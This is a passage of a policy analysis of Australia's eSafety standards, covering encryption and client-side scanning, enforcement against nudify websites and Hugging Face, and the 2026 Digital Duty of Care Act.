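Section 22(2) of the DIS Standard and section 21(2) of the RES Standard require providers to deter people from using the service for child exploitation or pro-terror material, and to disrupt their attempts to do so. These duties cover both new and known material, and they have no exception for encryption, systemic weaknesses or technical feasibility. Providers need not use technology unless it is "appropriate", but the examples in the standards include systems that scan for known abuse images. The detection sections also state that they do "not affect the operation of" the duty to deter and disrupt, which makes it harder to argue that their exceptions apply to that duty.

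Digital rights groups and several companies complained during the consultation that the feasibility exception did not extend to this duty. eSafety kept the duty separate so that services with a limited ability to detect known material would still take meaningful steps against abuse.

eSafety could therefore argue from the wording alone that client-side scanning is an appropriate way for a large encrypted service to disrupt abuse. I expect that argument would fail, because accepting it would make the encryption exceptions almost pointless.

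In her guidance, the eSafety Commissioner also assures providers that they don't have to "build back doors" or undermine end-to-end encryption. But the November 2024 statements extended the encryption protections only to alternative action, not to the duty to deter and disrupt. For that duty, encrypted services still depend partly on an assurance outside the legal text, which was Apple's original complaint.

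eSafety's suggestions do include something close to a mild form of client-side scanning. One example of alternative action is to blur potential abuse material or show a warning. In an encrypted chat, an app could recognise such an image only on the user's device. Apple already does something similar with Communication Safety, which detects nudity in images that children send or receive and gives them a chance to stop. All of the processing happens on the device, and Apple doesn't get access to the content. The privacy objection is much weaker when the app tells only the user what it has found. The protection is weaker too, because an adult offender can ignore a warning.

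### Signal's threat to leave Australia

Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, criticised scanning in a 2024 interview with Guardian Australia. She made her widely reported threat to withdraw Signal from Australia in July 2025, when the standards were already in force. That threat concerned compelled back doors, at a time of pressure from the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the domestic security agency.

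The threat is therefore poor evidence of what the standards require. The standards' detection duties expressly do not make an encrypted service build a new way to decrypt messages. An order to build one would more plausibly come under the separate laws on assistance to police and security agencies, which have their own limits and definition of a systemic weakness.

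## How the rules have been used against nudify services and Hugging Face

eSafety could enforce the standards from 22 December 2024, but it chose to hold back for six months so that services had more time to comply. During that period it would act only in exceptional circumstances, such as serious or deliberate non-compliance. Since then its pressure has led a large nudify provider to leave Australia for a time, and Hugging Face to change its terms of service. It had less success with ClothOff, a nudify website whose email address stopped working.

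### Warnings, directions and fines

eSafety usually starts by giving a company that breaches a standard a formal warning, which carries no fine. If the company still doesn't comply, eSafety can fine it through an infringement notice, or ask a court for an injunction or a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

A company that breaches a standard is immediately liable to a penalty, but one that breaches a code is liable only if it then disobeys a written direction to comply. This is probably why eSafety began its 2025 nudify case with a warning and its 2026 cases with directions.

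The maximum penalty is a serious threat to a company with investors, staff and a reputation, but less of one to a small overseas website operator, because eSafety would have to find the operator, win in court and then collect the money. Losing Australian visitors may be a more realistic threat to such a site.

On 23 June 2025, the day after the six months ended, Inman Grant wrote to a wide range of services with her enforcement priorities for the next six months. These were generative AI, detecting and disrupting abuse and pro-terror material, handling user reports properly, building in safety features such as private default settings for children, and employing enough trust and safety staff. She warned that eSafety might test services itself and would generally publish details of any enforcement action.

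### ClothOff's vanishing email address

The emails between eSafety (2024) and ClothOff began on 3 October 2024, eleven weeks before the standards took effect. eSafety suggested that ClothOff check whether it was a high impact generative AI service and listed some duties that might apply.

ClothOff replied in November, thanked eSafety and asked for help. It had concluded that "our service belongs to class 1A", the most serious category, which includes child sexual exploitation material. It then wondered whether it was class 1C, which eSafety was leaving to later codes. eSafety explained that the classes describe material, not services, and that the DIS Standard was likely to apply to ClothOff.

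On 5 December ClothOff wrote that it had "already made changes on the project" to meet the coming rules, but it didn't say what the changes were. eSafety asked the same evening and again on 8 January 2025, when the standard was in force. The January message bounced because the domain clothoff.io no longer existed. Twenty-three minutes later eSafety tried an address at clothoff.net.

The released emails contain no answer. A copy of Inman Grant's general letter, sent to the dead clothoff.io address in June, also bounced. The correspondence ends there, with no formal warning or other enforcement step against ClothOff.

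ClothOff's question about classes was a plausible mistake for someone new to the Australian scheme, so its emails were not necessarily stalling. The emails don't make clear whether ClothOff had started to block photos of children, had left Australia or had moved to another domain. They do show how much eSafety depended on the operator's cooperation. eSafety had asked twice what had changed, and a lapsed domain was enough to interrupt the conversation.

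### The UK-based provider leaves and returns

In September 2025 eSafety sent a formal warning to a UK-based company that ran two of the world's most visited nudify websites. eSafety withheld the company's name to avoid promoting it. It also did not say which standard the company had breached, but this was presumably the DIS Standard, which covers AI image generators.

According to eSafety, the two sites attracted about 100,000 Australian visitors a month, and school pupils had used them to make explicit deepfakes of their classmates. The sites advertised undressing "any girl" and had options called "schoolgirl" and "sex mode". To escape the strictest AI duties, a company would need to show that the risk of child abuse images is immaterial, and one that sells a "schoolgirl" option would struggle to show that.

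In November eSafety announced that the company had withdrawn three services from Australia. The company could have stayed under the standard if it had added effective safeguards, but it presumably found it cheaper to block Australians.

The withdrawal was also temporary. By May 2026 the three services had relaunched under a new owner. eSafety (2026) said they had additional safety measures, including mandatory age checks.

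Age checks are a sensible response to schoolchildren making the images. But they do not stop an adult from making such images from a photo of a child, which the standard requires the provider to prevent. eSafety did not say what the other safety measures were, so it is unclear whether the relaunched services now meet the standard or have mainly dealt with underage use.

### Hugging Face changes its terms

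eSafety announced the change at Hugging Face alongside the UK company's withdrawal. Australians had downloaded models from hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and used them to make child sexual exploitation material, including depictions of real children and of abuse survivors. eSafety had also seen these platforms hosting nudify models.

After eSafety raised compliance concerns, Hugging Face changed its terms of service. Every account holder must now take steps to minimise the risk that models they upload will be used to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face must enforce the terms if it learns of a breach.

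This is largely what the DIS Standard had required of model platforms since December 2024, so the change came almost eleven months late. eSafety appears to have obtained it through discussion, without a formal warning.

The new terms apply to all account holders, so an Australian rule has changed the contract for people around the world who upload models to Hugging Face. This affects more people than anything eSafety achieved by getting a website to block Australians.

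It is unclear whether the change has made much practical difference. A clause in the terms is unlikely to deter someone who uploads a model intended for abuse. The clause is more useful once the model has been uploaded, because it gives Hugging Face clear grounds to delete the model and gives eSafety something specific to enforce.

eSafety gave no figures for models removed or accounts closed. Nor did SBS's *Deepfake 'nudify' services used by thousands of Australians blocked by government*, which largely repeated eSafety's account. eSafety has been able to demand such figures in a compliance report since December 2025, but its nudify announcements of May and June 2026 mention no such demand.

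### The 2026 actions under the Age-Restricted Material Codes

eSafety's next nudify cases relied on different rules. The Age-Restricted Material Codes, which the industry drafted and which took effect in March 2026, are meant to keep children away from pornography and other adult material. An AI service that lets users generate sexually explicit images must check that they are adults.

eSafety can prove a breach of these codes more easily than a breach of the DIS Standard, because it only has to show that a site generates explicit images and doesn't check ages properly. It doesn't have to show that the site can produce images of children. But a nudify site can comply with the codes and still let adults make fake nudes of other adults.

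In May 2026 eSafety directed an Argentina-based nudify service, which had ignored an earlier approach, to comply within 14 days. This was eSafety's first enforcement action under these codes for systemic non-compliance. If the company did not comply, eSafety could seek civil penalties or issue notices requiring search engines to remove links to the site.

The threat worked, at least temporarily. In June, eSafety announced in *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts* that the service and two associated ones had shut Australians out. Their landing pages were still visible, but the content was blurred and users could not log in. The services said they would stay offline until they had suitable age checks.

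eSafety also issued a direction to another nudify service in early June, and that company promised to comply within three weeks. eSafety then declared that the seven most widely used nudify services in Australia had "either withdrawn access, or taken measures to comply".

That total of seven includes the three UK services, which had already returned with age checks. Another three were offline but planned to come back, and the last had only promised to comply. Michael West Media's *Deepfake AIs shut down as beefed-up social ban looms* reported that all seven had withdrawn or introduced age verification, which presented the last service's promise as something it had already done.

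All these actions were against specialised nudify services, not general chatbots such as xAI's Grok. eSafety said it was also examining whether app stores and search engines were meeting their obligations over the nudify apps and websites people could reach through them.

### Whether fewer people are making fake nudes

eSafety is the source of nearly all the evidence that its actions worked. Its announcements are good evidence that particular sites blocked Australians, since anyone in Australia could check. They are weaker evidence about how many people stopped making fake nudes.

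The traffic figures are rough. In September 2025 eSafety attributed about 100,000 monthly *visitors* to two UK-run services, and in November about 100,000 monthly *visits* to three. SBS reported this as 100,000 Australians. Someone who visits five times counts as five visits, so the number of people was probably much smaller. For the Argentina-based service, eSafety reported nearly 40,000 visits a month in May and 50,000 in June.

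Some users of the UK services probably switched to other services. eSafety reported that Australian traffic to the Argentina-based service increased sharply in the roughly six months between the UK provider's withdrawal and May 2026. That timing is what we would expect if users had switched, but it doesn't prove that they did.

Even if all 50,000 visits came from former users of the UK services, that would be only half of the earlier traffic. The rest may have disappeared, which would be a success, or moved to smaller sites that eSafety wasn't counting. Some people may also have used a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country. In 2025 eSafety warned parents and schools about the spread of open-source nudify apps that anyone with a smartphone could easily use.

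The number of children harmed would be a better measure than web traffic. Before the September warning, eSafety had received more reports from under-18s about digitally altered images in 18 months than in the previous seven years, more than doubling the total. Four in five of these reports involved females being targeted. Inman Grant believed the UK provider's withdrawal would have "a tangible impact" on the number of victims in schools, but eSafety's 2026 announcements included no comparable figures to test this.

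Such figures would be hard to interpret anyway, because reports could rise if schools got better at recognising deepfakes, even if pupils were making fewer of them.

There is still a reasonable case that the actions helped. A teenager who acts on impulse may give up if the best-known site doesn't load or asks for proof of age, though a determined adult is much harder to stop this way. Inman Grant spoke of "adding friction", which is a more modest and believable aim than removing the tools.

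### The Digital Duty of Care Act

Parliament passed the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Act 2026 on 25 November 2026. The Act gives eSafety new powers against nudify services and is set to replace the standards.

The government argued that the existing system was out of date and needed to change. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026) cites an independent review of the Online Safety Act, which found that the system had not kept pace with rapid changes online.

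#### Powers over nudify apps and websites

The Australian Government's September draft, the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), shows how the government meant the nudify power to work. The Commissioner must be satisfied, on reasonable grounds, that an app or website was designed mainly to generate fake nude material or that people mainly use it for that. She can then order an app store to remove the app, or a search engine to remove links to it, and can order either to remove advertising for the service. They have 24 hours to comply unless she allows longer, and they can ask a tribunal to review her decision.

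This would fix two weaknesses in the earlier rules. The Commissioner would not have to show that a service could make images of children or had failed to check ages, so the power would cover sites that make fake nudes only of adults. She would also no longer need a reply from the operator, and Apple and Google are much easier to reach than ClothOff was.

Removing links alone, though, leaves the website available to anyone who knows its address. The Act appears to deal with this too. Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reported in December 2026 that the new powers were in force and included removal and blocking notices.

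The words "mainly" and "predominantly" narrow this power considerably. A general chatbot or photo editor that sometimes produces fake nudes would fall outside it, however many it produced, as long as most of its use was for something else. Hugging Face would also fall outside it, although a nudify app built on one of its models might be covered.

#### The end of the codes and standards

The September draft repeals the part of the Online Safety Act that provides for industry codes and standards. The repeal takes effect a year after the bill receives royal assent and becomes law. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee (2026), in *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026*, reports that the House of Representatives amended the bill, so details may have changed. But The News International's *Australia tightens rules on internet platforms with new harmful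 content law* (2026) also reported that the new law replaces the existing codes. If Parliament kept the draft's timetable, the standards will lapse around the end of 2027, about three years after they took effect.

In their place, companies will have a general duty to protect users. Johnson and Ambrose (2026), in *Comments to Australia’s Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*, describe a duty to take "appropriate action" to keep users safe, assess risks and use "effective measures" to reduce them. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, they object that the concept is vague and compliance will be costly.

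Vagueness could also be a problem for eSafety. The DIS Standard specifies what a model platform must put in its contract with uploaders, and eSafety can check this by reading the contract. It is harder to prove that a platform's action was not "appropriate". But a general duty can cover a new kind of service without eSafety having to write another standard first.

The penalties will be much larger. According to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026), the government originally proposed a maximum of A$109 million, but raised it to 5 per cent of a company's global revenue in a deal with the Greens, whose votes it needed in the Senate. For a large technology company, that could be billions of dollars. For a small nudify operator, it may be less than the A$49.5 million that eSafety has threatened so far, though either sum would be difficult to collect.

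*Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reports that the law is also meant to let people sue social media companies whose design or operation harms them. This may help someone whose fake nude spreads on a large platform, but it is less likely to help against an anonymous website operator.

The new system may not last either, because Angus Taylor, the opposition leader, called the law "authoritarian" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The US ambassador also objected, arguing that vaguely defined harms and large penalties would lead platforms to censor lawful speech.

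#### What happens to the encryption exceptions

When the standards end, their exceptions for encryption will end too. Encrypted services will then depend on whatever protection the new Act or rules made under it provide.

In their October submission on the bill, Johnson and Ambrose urged Australia not to let the minister, the Commissioner or anyone else "require or incentivize companies to break or weaken encryption". They also opposed any power to make companies withhold encryption from particular users, such as teenagers. The word "incentivize" matters because a general duty of care could pressure encrypted services without mentioning encryption. A company facing a penalty of 5 per cent of its global revenue might decide it was safer to scan users' devices, even if no one had ordered it to.
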